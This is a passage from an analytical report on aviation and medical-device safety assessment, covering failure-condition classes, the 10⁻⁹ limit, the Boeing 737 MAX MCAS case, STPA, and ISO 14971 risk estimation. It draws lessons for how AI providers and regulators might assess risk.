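| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³, for reference only | The same check |
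| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | Service history of similar systems, or a qualitative analysis |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | Detailed analysis, usually with numbers |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | Detailed analysis, usually with numbers |

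Quantitative analysis is therefore normal only for the two most severe classes of failure condition. Even for these, engineering judgment may be enough if the system is very simple and conventional, or if the manufacturer can show rigorously that it closely resembles one that already complies. For major failure conditions, the FAA sometimes expects failure rates when a complex system has no backup.

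The safety requirements for the S18's brakes show how much the class depends on circumstances. V1 is the speed above which pilots can no longer safely abandon a take-off.

| Failure condition | Must be | Class this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of all wheel braking during landing or an abandoned take-off | Extremely remote | Hazardous |
| Loss of braking on one side, together with loss of the rudder or nose wheel steering | Extremely remote | Hazardous |
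| All wheels brake and lock unintentionally before V1 | Extremely remote | Hazardous |
| All wheels brake unintentionally after V1 | Extremely improbable | Catastrophic |
| One wheel brakes during take-off without locking, and nobody notices | Extremely improbable | Catastrophic |

The acceptable probability of unintended braking of all the wheels is a hundred times lower once the aircraft passes V1, because the pilots then have to take off. The last entry's class presumably reflects the danger that a dragging brake could overheat and start a fire after the wheels retract.

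All of this can be done without failure data or even a finished design, but it depends on experts thinking of the right failures. *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a NASA paper by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, points out that ARP4761A specifies what the table of hazards must contain but gives very little guidance on how to identify functions or account for interactions between systems. Different experts can therefore derive different functions for the same aircraft. If those functions are wrong, the manufacturer may test the aircraft rigorously against the wrong requirements.

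*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to draft hazard scenarios from incident reports. Qualified analysts still classify severity, and the scenarios do not count towards certification until they have been through the normal process.

### From a first design to the built aircraft

In the preliminary assessment, analysts check whether a proposed design could meet the requirements and add more detailed ones where necessary. The S18's brakes went through four versions. The first had one brake computer and one hydraulic circuit, with an accumulator (a store of hydraulic pressure) as backup. Citing service experience, analysts then added two requirements: at least two independent sources of hydraulic pressure, and a two-channel computer together with several modes of braking.

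Simple arithmetic also shows the need for a second hydraulic supply. Suppose each supply fails once in 100,000 hours, and ignore the accumulator. With one supply, the aircraft would lose its brakes about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, a hundred times the limit for a hazardous failure condition. With two independent supplies, the probability that both fail during a five-hour flight is (5 × 10⁻⁵)² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is well within the limit.

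The second version of the brake system had two hydraulic circuits and two computers. If the main circuit lost pressure, a valve switched the brakes to the other circuit, which the pedals controlled mechanically. If that circuit's pump failed too, an accumulator held enough pressure to stop the aircraft. The third version replaced the two computers with a single dual-channel one, which was cheaper and easier to maintain but had to meet the same safety objectives. The fourth moved the accumulator and changed what controlled the valve.

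Bozzano and colleagues then built computer models of the designs for the S18, a published teaching example, and had software check them automatically. With this more systematic method, they found that one flaw affected more of the designs than SAE had reported.

Once engineers have built the system, the final assessment checks that it meets the requirements. Analysts replace estimates with test results and updated failure rates. An assessment of the whole aircraft then combines the individual system assessments, because several failures that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together.

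The analysts can choose from several methods at each stage:

| Method | What the analysts do |
|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis | List the ways each part or function can fail and work out what would follow |
| Fault tree or dependence diagram | Work back from a failure condition to the combinations of failures that cause it |
| Markov analysis | Model how failures and repairs move a system from one state to another |
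| Zonal safety analysis | Look for equipment that could damage its neighbours in each part of the aircraft |
| Particular risk analysis | Follow one outside event, such as a burst tyre or lightning, through all the systems it could hit |
| Common mode analysis | Look for a shared error or defect behind supposedly independent failures |
| Cascading effects analysis | Trace how one failure spreads through systems that depend on one another |
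| Model-based safety analysis | Build a computer model of the system and its failures, from which software derives the results |

The last two are recent additions. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* lists model-based analysis among the 2023 changes, along with whole-aircraft assessments that practitioners had long done informally. DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B* describes both methods as new in ARP4761A. The committees thus wrote down some practices only after engineers had used them for years, whereas the Code demands methods at the forefront.

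The zonal, particular risk and common mode analyses test whether failures are as independent as assumed in a fault tree. In the brake example, a zonal analysis might show that the pipes of both hydraulic circuits run side by side through the wheel well. A particular risk analysis would examine whether a bursting tyre could cut both sets of pipes, and a common mode analysis whether both channels of the brake computer could contain the same software error. These analyses rely more on drawings and inspections than on statistics.

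### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic failures goes back to the certification of the supersonic airliner Concorde. The FAA describes how British regulators derived it:

1. In the 1960s, severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. The regulators roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together.
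3. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions.
4. Divided equally, the total gave each of them 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The first figure came from experience, the second was a rough estimate, and the third was assumed for convenience. The FAA adopted the resulting limit in 1982 and still uses it.

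The limit is also approximate. The FAA asks for a probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ and accepts a result up to three times higher, or more in some cases, because failure data are imprecise. If an aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each at 3 × 10⁻⁹, the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times what the British regulators had allowed.

Even if each failure condition is "extremely improbable", an accident may be likely across an aircraft type if there are many such conditions. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.09 times, so it would probably never happen. But 100 such conditions would be expected to cause about nine accidents. Actual designs do better, presumably because most failure conditions are far below the limit.

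The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single failure condition is too low to confirm by observation. A manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without an occurrence to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, far more than any type of airliner has flown. The FAA says its probability values are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed under this process have proved acceptably safe in service. That record supports the process as a whole, including the qualitative rules, rather than any one calculation.

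An AI provider that set a limit for each risk scenario would also have to assume how many scenarios there are, and it could make each one look acceptable by splitting it into smaller ones. Aviation partly avoids this by defining failure conditions by their effects, so all the ways to lose the brakes during landing count towards the same limit.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

Whatever the calculated probability of a catastrophic failure condition, the manufacturer must also assume that any single part can fail during any flight, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. A valve that fails once in ten billion hours would meet the numerical limit, but the design would still be unacceptable if that failure alone could bring down the aircraft.

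The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition is deterministic, and it predates the use of numerical probabilities. According to the FAA, regulators introduced probabilities to supplement engineering judgment as aircraft gained more critical systems with more complicated connections. The Concorde standard gave no probability for individual catastrophic failure conditions because no single failure was supposed to cause one.

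Under the single-failure rule, failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If together they would cause a catastrophic failure condition, the manufacturer has to change the design, and no one has to estimate how often a shared cause occurs. A nuclear analyst who suspects a shared cause instead adds a beta factor to the model, which raises the calculated risk. Applied to AI, the aviation rule would count two safeguards as one unless the provider could show that the same attack does not defeat both.

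There are narrow exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not happen, but the manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to show this. The FAA can also accept a single failure that is catastrophic only under extremely remote conditions. Separate rules cover some hazards, such as fragments thrown from an engine.

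### Failures that nobody notices

Redundancy works only if somebody notices when the first part fails. Suppose the S18's backup hydraulic supply could fail without warning, and mechanics checked it only every 1,000 flight hours. If each supply fails once in 100,000 hours on average, the probability that the backup has failed could reach 0.01 just before a check. The aircraft would then lose both supplies at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, 200 times the earlier result, even though each supply is as reliable as before.

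Until 2024, US rules did not stop an aircraft from being certified if a hidden failure combined with one other failure could be catastrophic. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that amended section 25.1309, explains that insufficient standards for hidden failures had contributed to accidents. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical and otherwise limit how long they can go undetected. One accepted way is to keep the probability that such a failure is present at or below 1 in 1,000. In the brake example, mechanics would have to check the backup every 100 hours instead of every 1,000.

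If a hidden failure and one further failure would together be catastrophic, the further failure must also be no more frequent than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The manufacturer must still meet the overall limit of 10⁻⁹, so it cannot let the hidden failure reach its limit of 10⁻³ while the further failure is at 10⁻⁵ (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸). The two individual limits prevent the manufacturer from relying almost entirely on one very reliable part while the other may have been broken for months.

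The FAA also expects manufacturers to use "current state-of-the-art technology" to detect hidden failures. The phrase refers here to the aircraft's monitoring equipment, whereas Measure 3.3 of the Code uses the same phrase for the method of analysis.

### The data behind the numbers

Component failure rates come from service records where possible, preferably for the same or similar parts in a similar environment. The FAA wants the steady rate from the middle of a part's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. The rate should cover all causes of failure. The manufacturer must justify its sources and assumptions, including the claim that failures are independent.

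For outside conditions, the FAA lists probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification. Many come from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which studied them for the agency. For example, a cargo compartment fire has a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, and an abandoned take-off has a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

Some entries in the list give accepted figures that differ widely. For a stall, the older figure is 10⁻⁵ per flight and the newer one is 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 200 times lower. For conditions that require a stall warning, the two figures differ by a factor of 2,500. A manufacturer could therefore meet a limit using one figure and miss it by a wide margin using the other.

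If the list gives no accepted probability for a condition, such as flight into icing worse than the aircraft is certified for, the manufacturer must assume that the condition occurs unless it can justify a lower probability. This default requires no data, so an AI provider without evidence on how often people attempt a certain attack could likewise assume that somebody will and estimate only whether the attack would succeed.

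Judging a design only by its calculated probability of failure can lead to a bad design, even when the data are good. If an uncontrolled cargo fire is catastrophic and fires start with a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, the extinguishing system could fail one time in 35 and the combined probability would still be 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA therefore sets a minimum standard that any single failure that disables such a system should meet the limits for a major failure condition, however rare fires are.

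New systems have no service record, so a manufacturer may be unable to validate critical data. It should then build extra caution into the analysis or the design, or show that the uncertainty does not change the conclusion. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer can collect data and use them to relax the precautions, for example by extending the time between inspections. A provider could similarly release an AI model with strict limits on access and loosen them as it collects data on use, although a record of normal use would reveal little about determined attackers.

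### Cases without a probability

The FAA exempts some equipment from the probability requirements. On a real S18, certain single brake failures would not have to meet a probability limit per flight hour. Instead, a separate rule says that such a failure may at most double the stopping distance. The FAA's reason for the exemption is that these failures could happen in circumstances too diverse for a structured estimate of their outcome or frequency.

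Evacuation slides and emergency lighting are a similar case. An evacuation can happen for so many reasons that the agency "has not been able to define appropriate scenarios", so it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. When scenarios are too varied to model, a regulator can limit the damage or prescribe a safeguard directly, which makes this one of the most useful aviation precedents for general-purpose AI.

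Manufacturers do not assign probabilities to errors in software and complex electronics either. They use development assurance for these, with more rigorous specification and checking where a failure would be more severe.

Pilots' mistakes are the most important case. Nuclear analysts estimate the probability of human errors, though not very well. The FAA does not consider such estimates feasible for flight crews. If specialists judge that the pilots would recognise the problem and that the necessary action would not overload them, the analysis may treat the action as successful, which in effect sets the pilots' probability of failure to zero. This assumption was central to the two accidents that did most to discredit aircraft safety assessment.

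### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed, killing 157 people. In both cases a false reading from one sensor had activated flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

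Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's new engines changed how it handled when the nose was very high. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and limited it to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the nose to the airflow, but MCAS used only one at a time.

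#### How Boeing classed the failure

In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake and moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing classed this failure as major in normal flight. It assumed that the pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, pull back on the control column, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the stabiliser's motor. It also assumed they would respond within about four seconds.

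The rules allow a single failure to cause a major failure condition, so relying on one sensor did not break them. The major classification also did not require the detailed failure analysis that is normal for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. Such an analysis would probably have drawn attention to the sensor.

Boeing did use a simulator to test its assumption about pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in September 2019 that these tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the false sensor reading that caused it. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong amid these alarms, while MCAS could move the stabiliser again five seconds after they had corrected it.

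#### What the reviews found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in its certification documents. Information about MCAS was scattered across documents that went to different groups. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that key FAA certification engineers had been unaware of the software's increased power. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

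Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reactions were wrong, although they were consistent with industry guidelines at the time. In September 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence against its assumption years before the first crash but did not change the hazard classification.

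#### Which rules changed

US regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. Before it could fly again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event, and never push harder than the pilots could counter with the control column.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which, among other things, instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times. The FAA did so in its 2024 guidance, under which manufacturers should verify that the crew would recognise a warning and could act in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and whether other effects of the failure would make a response harder.

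The 737 MAX accidents had less influence on the same year's amendment to section 25.1309 than its timing suggests. The amendment's limits on hidden failures come from recommendations that a working group completed in 2010, and EASA had adopted them in January 2020. The four NTSB recommendations that the FAA cites in support all predate the accidents. The main lesson of the 737 MAX, about how to treat pilots' reactions, went into guidance rather than the section's requirements.

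### Did the method fail or its application?

The case that Boeing misapplied the method is strong. If Boeing had classed mistaken activation of MCAS as catastrophic, the existing rules would have prohibited a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it. Even the hazardous class would have required a probability of around 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which a single sensor could hardly have met. The method also called for analysts to consider all the effects of a failure and to update the assessment when the design changed. If misapplication was the problem, the remedy is better oversight and more candour from manufacturers.

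Critics reply that the method made the mistake easy to make because it concentrates on failures. The MCAS software did what its designers had specified, and the danger came from how it interacted with a bad sensor and confused pilots. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* had made this argument about the older edition of the standard, using the same wheel brake example, and proposed an alternative called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

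STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts diagram the people, software and organisations that control a system, with the commands each gives and the information each receives. They ask when a command could be dangerous, including when nothing has broken. For MCAS, they would ask when a nose-down command would be unsafe and what could lead the software to give it anyway. A related report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, concluded that STPA found hazards the standard process had missed, especially in software, human factors and operations.

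Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report on an FAA-sponsored trial. About 20 FAA specialists took part, with others from EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the UN's aviation organisation. Most believed that STPA would catch the problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current methods. This is weak evidence because they gave their opinion years after the causes became public. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors.

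Stronger evidence comes from another part of the trial, in which participants applied STPA to real aircraft systems without knowing which problems had since emerged in operation. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found flaws that professional teams using standard methods had missed. However, the projects were small, and success depended on having an experienced STPA practitioner in the team.

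The 737 MAX supports both views, though the second explains more. Boeing could have classed the failure correctly with its existing method, and the rules for catastrophic failures would then have worked. But the severity classification, the most consequential decision, came early, depended on a judgment about human behaviour, and received less scrutiny because its result was reassuring. Since the rules reserve detailed analysis for failures classed as severe, they cannot easily catch a severe failure misclassed as mild.

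The same error is possible under the Code. If a provider rates a risk "moderate" because it assumes its staff will notice misuse and intervene, it may never examine what happens if they are slow to do so. An AI Office reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the risks a provider has rated low and ask which assumptions about people those ratings depend on.

Regulators may also have trouble getting companies to use better methods. According to the specialists in the FAA's trial, manufacturers have little reason to submit an analysis that reveals new problems, since it could delay certification and invite questions that competitors never face. The FAA also had no guidance for reviewing an analysis based on STPA. If the AI Office wants providers to go beyond best practice under Measure 3.3, it will have to make sure that those who find more risks by using a more thorough method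 do not fare worse than those who use a less thorough one.

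## Medical device risk management under ISO 14971

Of the three regimes, medical device risk management is the closest to the Code. Its standard, ISO 14971 (*Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices*, 2019), requires manufacturers to work through a fixed series of steps and record the results, but lets them choose their own methods and decide how much risk is acceptable. They have no numerical target comparable to the published objective for core damage frequency in nuclear power or the limit on how often catastrophic failures may occur in aviation.

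The binding requirements of ISO 14971, which have to suit every kind of medical device, fill only about ten pages, while ARP4761A is 692 pages long. The first edition of ISO 14971 appeared in 2000, and ISO confirmed the current edition in March 2025.

### Requirements and guidance

In ISO 14971 the word "shall" marks a requirement, and the annexes are only explanatory. Practical advice is in a separate document, ISO/TR 24971, but manufacturers may meet the standard in other ways. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023) reproduces the 2020 text of ISO/TR 24971 unchanged. DIN's *Medical devices*, a project listing from the German standards body, dates the start of work on a successor to July 2026. A companion document on machine learning came out in June, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning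 finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026).

The guidance describes six techniques for analysing risk:

| Technique | Where the analysts start | When it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard analysis | The materials, equipment and surroundings | Early, when few design details exist |
| Fault tree analysis | A harm or hazardous situation, traced back to its causes | Early |
| Event tree analysis | An initiating event, followed forward | Early |
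| Failure mode and effects analysis | One failed part or process step at a time | Once the design is fairly mature |
| Hazard and operability study | Deviations from normal use, prompted by words such as "more" or "none" | Early |
| Hazard analysis and critical control points | The critical steps in a manufacturing process | Late |

ISO 14971 requires none of these techniques. The guidance recommends combining them because each can miss some risks. Failure mode and effects analysis, for example, is poorly suited to backup systems because it considers one failure at a time. It is also a poor way to find hazards in a device that works as designed, such as a scalpel, but the standard requires manufacturers to look for hazards in normal operation as well as after a fault.

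### From the plan to the hazardous situation

The manufacturer starts with a risk management plan that assigns responsibilities, sets the criteria for acceptable risk, and describes how the company will check its safeguards and collect information after release. The guidance stresses that the criteria should be set before the analysis, because a company that already knows its results might choose criteria to fit them.

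Next the manufacturer describes the intended use: the medical condition, patients, users and surroundings. It must also document "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which ISO defines as use the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Such misuse may be accidental or deliberate.

The guidance gives the example of a single-use device whose manufacturer printed warnings against reuse. Tests with users showed that people understood the warnings but that some would probably reuse the device anyway. The warnings had therefore not removed the risk, and the manufacturer might need a safeguard that does not depend on the user's cooperation. An AI provider that relies on its terms of use to prevent misuse is in much the same position.

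ISO 14971 also covers data and systems security, so a manufacturer has to consider tampering with a pump's software in the same process as a worn-out battery. SSG-3 and ARP4761A leave deliberate attacks to other documents. The medical standard is therefore the better precedent for the malicious uses the Code addresses, although it offers no good way to estimate how often attacks will occur.

The manufacturer then lists the hazards, which are potential sources of harm, such as electricity, bacteria or a wrong dose. The guidance includes 37 questions to help with this, such as how people might misuse the device and whether it has a degree of autonomy. It warns manufacturers not to treat the questions as a checklist, and suggests that they add their own questions and look at incident reports for similar devices.

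A hazard does no harm until events expose somebody to it. ISO calls the resulting circumstance a hazardous situation. In one of its examples, a patient carrying static electricity touches an insulin infusion pump, and the discharge disables both the pump and its alarms. The hazardous situation is that a patient with high blood sugar gets no insulin and nobody receives a warning. The possible harms are minor organ damage and reduced consciousness.

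### Probability in two parts

For each hazardous situation, the manufacturer estimates the probability and severity of the harm. ISO suggests splitting the probability into P1, the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2, the probability that it then leads to harm:

P = P1 × P2

The split is optional, but it lets people estimate the part they know about. Engineers can test how a pump responds to static electricity, while doctors can better judge what a few hours without insulin would do to a patient.

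Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a charged patient touches the pump in 1 use out of 100, and that 1 in 100 of these discharges disables both the pump and the alarm. P1 is then 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ per use. If 1 in 100 patients who miss insulin this way loses consciousness, P2 is 10⁻², and the probability of that harm is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per use.

As in a reactor PSA, the result depends on how the analysts treat shared causes. If they assumed that the discharge disables the pump and the alarm independently, each with a probability of 10⁻², they would get a P1 of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁴ and underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

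One hazardous situation can also lead to several harms. In an example from the guidance, worn insulation exposes a user to a live wire with a probability of 10⁻⁵. The user then has a 1 in 10 chance of a merely unpleasant shock, a 1 in 100 chance of a burn and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The overall probabilities of these harms are therefore 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸. An analyst who recorded only the most likely harm, or only the most severe, would leave out part of the risk.

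Manufacturers often sort the results into bands. The guidance's example calls a probability of at least 10⁻³ "frequent", then goes down in steps of ten through "probable", "occasional" and "remote" to "improbable", which is anything below 10⁻⁶. Manufacturers may express the probability per use, per device, per hour or for a whole population, and this choice can change the result completely. Suppose a hospital uses each pump 300 times a year for ten years:

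| Unit | Probability of harm | Band |
|---|---|---|
| One use | 10⁻⁶ | Remote |
| One pump for a year | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Probable |
| One pump for ten years | 3 × 10⁻³ | Frequent |

The pump is equally dangerous in all three rows. If 100,000 of these pumps were in service, about 30 patients a year would lose consciousness from this fault. ISO requires the manufacturer to record its system of categories, so an inspector can at least see which unit it chose. The Code's example of a risk rated "unlikely" is meaningless without a unit, such as one conversation, one year or the whole time a model is on the market.

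### When nobody can estimate the probability

The guidance recommends numbers when a manufacturer has enough data to be reasonably confident in them. Otherwise, it recommends qualitative expert judgment over a highly uncertain number. ISO chose not to require numbers because good data are often missing for entirely new devices and for security risks.

If the manufacturer can estimate only one of P1 and P2, it can set the other to 1. For the insulin pump, an unknown P2 would give a probability of harm of 10⁻⁴ per use, as if every missed dose caused harm. This is enough for a decision if the result is still negligible, or if the known probability is so high that the risk clearly needs reducing. Between these cases it is less helpful, because the estimate may be far too high and the manufacturer cannot tell by how much.

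Some risks cannot be estimated. The guidance gives the examples of software failure, sabotage, some toxic substances with no known safe dose, and new hazards such as the infectious agent of mad cow disease, when scientists did not know how easily it spreads. In these cases ISO requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences. The manufacturer then judges the risk by severity alone. It should try to prevent the hazardous situation, or else stop it from leading to harm. If it can do neither, it should make the harm less severe.

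ISO 14971 also requires the plan to contain criteria for accepting risks whose probability nobody can estimate. The manufacturer therefore has to decide how to treat such risks before it knows which ones they are. The Code lets providers describe probability in words, but it does not require them to plan for cases where they have no credible estimate.

Manufacturers cannot set priorities by worst-case severity alone, because almost any powerful device could kill someone in some circumstances. The guidance partly addresses this problem. It recommends more rigorous development and maintenance when a hidden design error would have worse consequences or when the safeguards outside the device are weaker. Aviation's development assurance follows similar reasoning.

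### Deciding what is acceptable

ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer's top management has to write a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk, and the risk management plan for each device applies that policy. The policy must ensure that the criteria are based on applicable regulations and relevant international standards. It must also take account of stakeholders' known concerns and the state of the art, which ISO uses to mean accepted good practice.

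Many manufacturers draw a matrix of probability against severity. The guidance's example has three regions: unacceptable risks, negligible risks, and risks in between, which the manufacturer investigates to see whether it can reduce them further. The manufacturer decides where the boundaries lie.

European law limits this freedom. Under ISO 14971 alone, a manufacturer can stop reducing a risk once it meets the manufacturer's own criteria, but the EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Suppose the maker of the insulin pump accepts any risk below 10⁻⁵ per use, and the risk from static electricity is already below that. Under the standard, it could leave the pump as it is. Under the Regulation, it would still have to add shielding if this made the pump safer without making it less useful.

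The Regulation also requires the remaining risks to be weighed against the benefits to the patient. ISO 14971 allows this comparison for an individual risk only if the risk fails the manufacturer's criteria and further reduction is impracticable. The manufacturer may not count its own commercial advantage as a benefit.

Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, show how manufacturers assess risk when data are missing. Some of the implanted parts are hard to replace and have to last for decades, which is longer than any manufacturer can test a new design. Manufacturers can run accelerated tests for particular kinds of failure and estimate the rest. The guidance says that the benefit of hearing outweighs the remaining risk in some cases but not in others. Whether a manufacturer judges the risk acceptable therefore depends partly on how confident it is in its reliability estimates.

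### Safeguards and the device as a whole

If a risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer has to consider safeguards in a fixed order of priority. It should first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings or training only as a last resort. ISO's reason is that a safe design tends to stay safe, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. The guidance gives examples:

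| Device and danger | Safer design | Protective measure | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syringe reused on another patient | Syringe that destroys itself after use | Clear sign that someone has used it | Warning against reuse |
| Ventilator that applies too much pressure after a software failure | Blower too weak to produce high pressure | Pressure relief valve | Instruction to use only the supplied hose |
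| X-ray machine that exposes staff to stray radiation | Not feasible | Lead shields and aprons | Radiation levels around the machine |

The ventilator's weak blower is the most interesting of these, because it works whatever the software does and however often the software fails.

The manufacturer must then verify that each safeguard is in the final product and that it reduces the risk. ISO suggests focusing on the second check when the data for estimating risks are poor. Suppose shielding is meant to cut the chance that a discharge disables the insulin pump from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer could support this claim with 95% confidence by applying about 3,000 discharges without a failure, which a laboratory can do. Directly demonstrating the resulting probability of harm, 10⁻⁷ per use, would take about 30 million uses without harm.

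Safeguards can also create new risks, so the manufacturer has to review their side effects. Safeguards that are sensible individually can still conflict. The guidance gives the example of an X-ray machine whose instructions tell staff never to leave an unconscious patient unattended, but also to stand behind a protective screen while taking the image.

Once the safeguards are in place, the manufacturer must evaluate the overall residual risk, meaning all the risk that remains. ISO/TR 24971 says the manufacturer cannot do this by adding up the individual risks, since they involve different harms and some have no probability estimate. The manufacturer can use fault trees to combine the different routes to the same harm, compare the device with similar ones on the market, or ask experts who are sufficiently independent of the design team. There is no preferred method, and the decision rests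 on expert judgment. The manufacturer must also tell users about significant residual risks.

### After release

Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer reviews whether it has carried out the risk management plan. The manufacturer keeps updating the risk management file for as long as the device is in use, because ISO does not consider modelling a substitute for experience with real users.

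The manufacturer must actively collect information instead of waiting for complaints. Sources include its own production line, repair records, scientific papers, incidents with similar devices and independent security researchers. It must check whether the information reveals an unknown hazard, changes a risk estimate, or shows that the state of the art has changed. If a risk is no longer acceptable, the manufacturer must reconsider its safeguards and should consider action on devices already sold, such as a recall. It must also investigate what went wrong in its risk management process and report the findings to top management.

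Hazardous situations that cause no harm are especially informative because they are much more common than those that do. In the example, 100,000 insulin pumps in service would be expected to have about 3,000 silent failures a year, but only 30 patients would lose consciousness. If repair records showed 9,000 silent failures in the first year, the manufacturer would know that its estimate of P1 was too low by a factor of about three, long before it could be confident about the rate of harm. The method works only if hospitals report failures that hurt nobody, and a busy nurse may switch to another pump without reporting the fault.

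AI providers could learn about P1 in the same way, by counting how often people get past a safeguard. They would learn less about P2, because they may never find out what somebody did with a dangerous answer.

### How regulators check the file

ISO repeatedly states that compliance "is checked by inspection" of the relevant documents. Unlike the NRC's system, the standard does not require external peer review, so any independent check must come from regulators or the bodies they appoint. BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2019* (2019) notes that authorities in the United States, Canada and Europe recognise the standard, but the legal effect of recognition varies.

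In the EU, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews its technical documentation, which includes the results of risk management. It generally examines the documentation of every device in the highest risk class and of a sample of devices in the middle classes. For most devices in the lowest class, the manufacturer declares conformity without a notified body. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, which gives the notified body some reason to be lenient, although national authorities supervise it.

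The European edition of ISO 14971, with its 2021 amendment, has been a harmonised standard under the Regulation since May 2022. Unlike signatories of the Code, a manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the legal requirements it covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. But an annex to the European edition makes clear that the manufacturer's policy on acceptable risk must itself comply with the Regulation, and following the process correctly does not prove that a particular pump is safe.

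The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most devices that need its clearance onto the market if they are "substantially equivalent" to one already sold. It requires much more evidence for the riskiest devices. The FDA recognises ISO 14971 as a consensus standard, so a manufacturer can declare conformity instead of submitting some of the supporting documentation. The FDA can still ask for more documentation, and the declaration does not guarantee clearance.

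The FDA also inspects factories. Its quality rules used to mention risk analysis only once, as part of checking a design. Since February 2026 they have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality management, which requires documented risk management throughout the making of a product. ISO 13485 refers to ISO 14971 only in a note, so American manufacturers may still use another process.

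### Evidence on how well the process works

From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, including injuries and deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The agency concluded that the industry had systemic problems with design, manufacturing and incident reporting. These problems occurred even though ISO 14971 had been available since 2000. But the reports do not show how many pumps were in use, whether the pump caused each event, or how well the manufacturers had followed the standard.

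The FDA responded with guidance in 2014 recommending that manufacturers of infusion pumps submit a safety assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to the evidence for it. Unlike a list of hazards and safeguards, an assurance case also requires the manufacturer to explain why its safeguards are enough.

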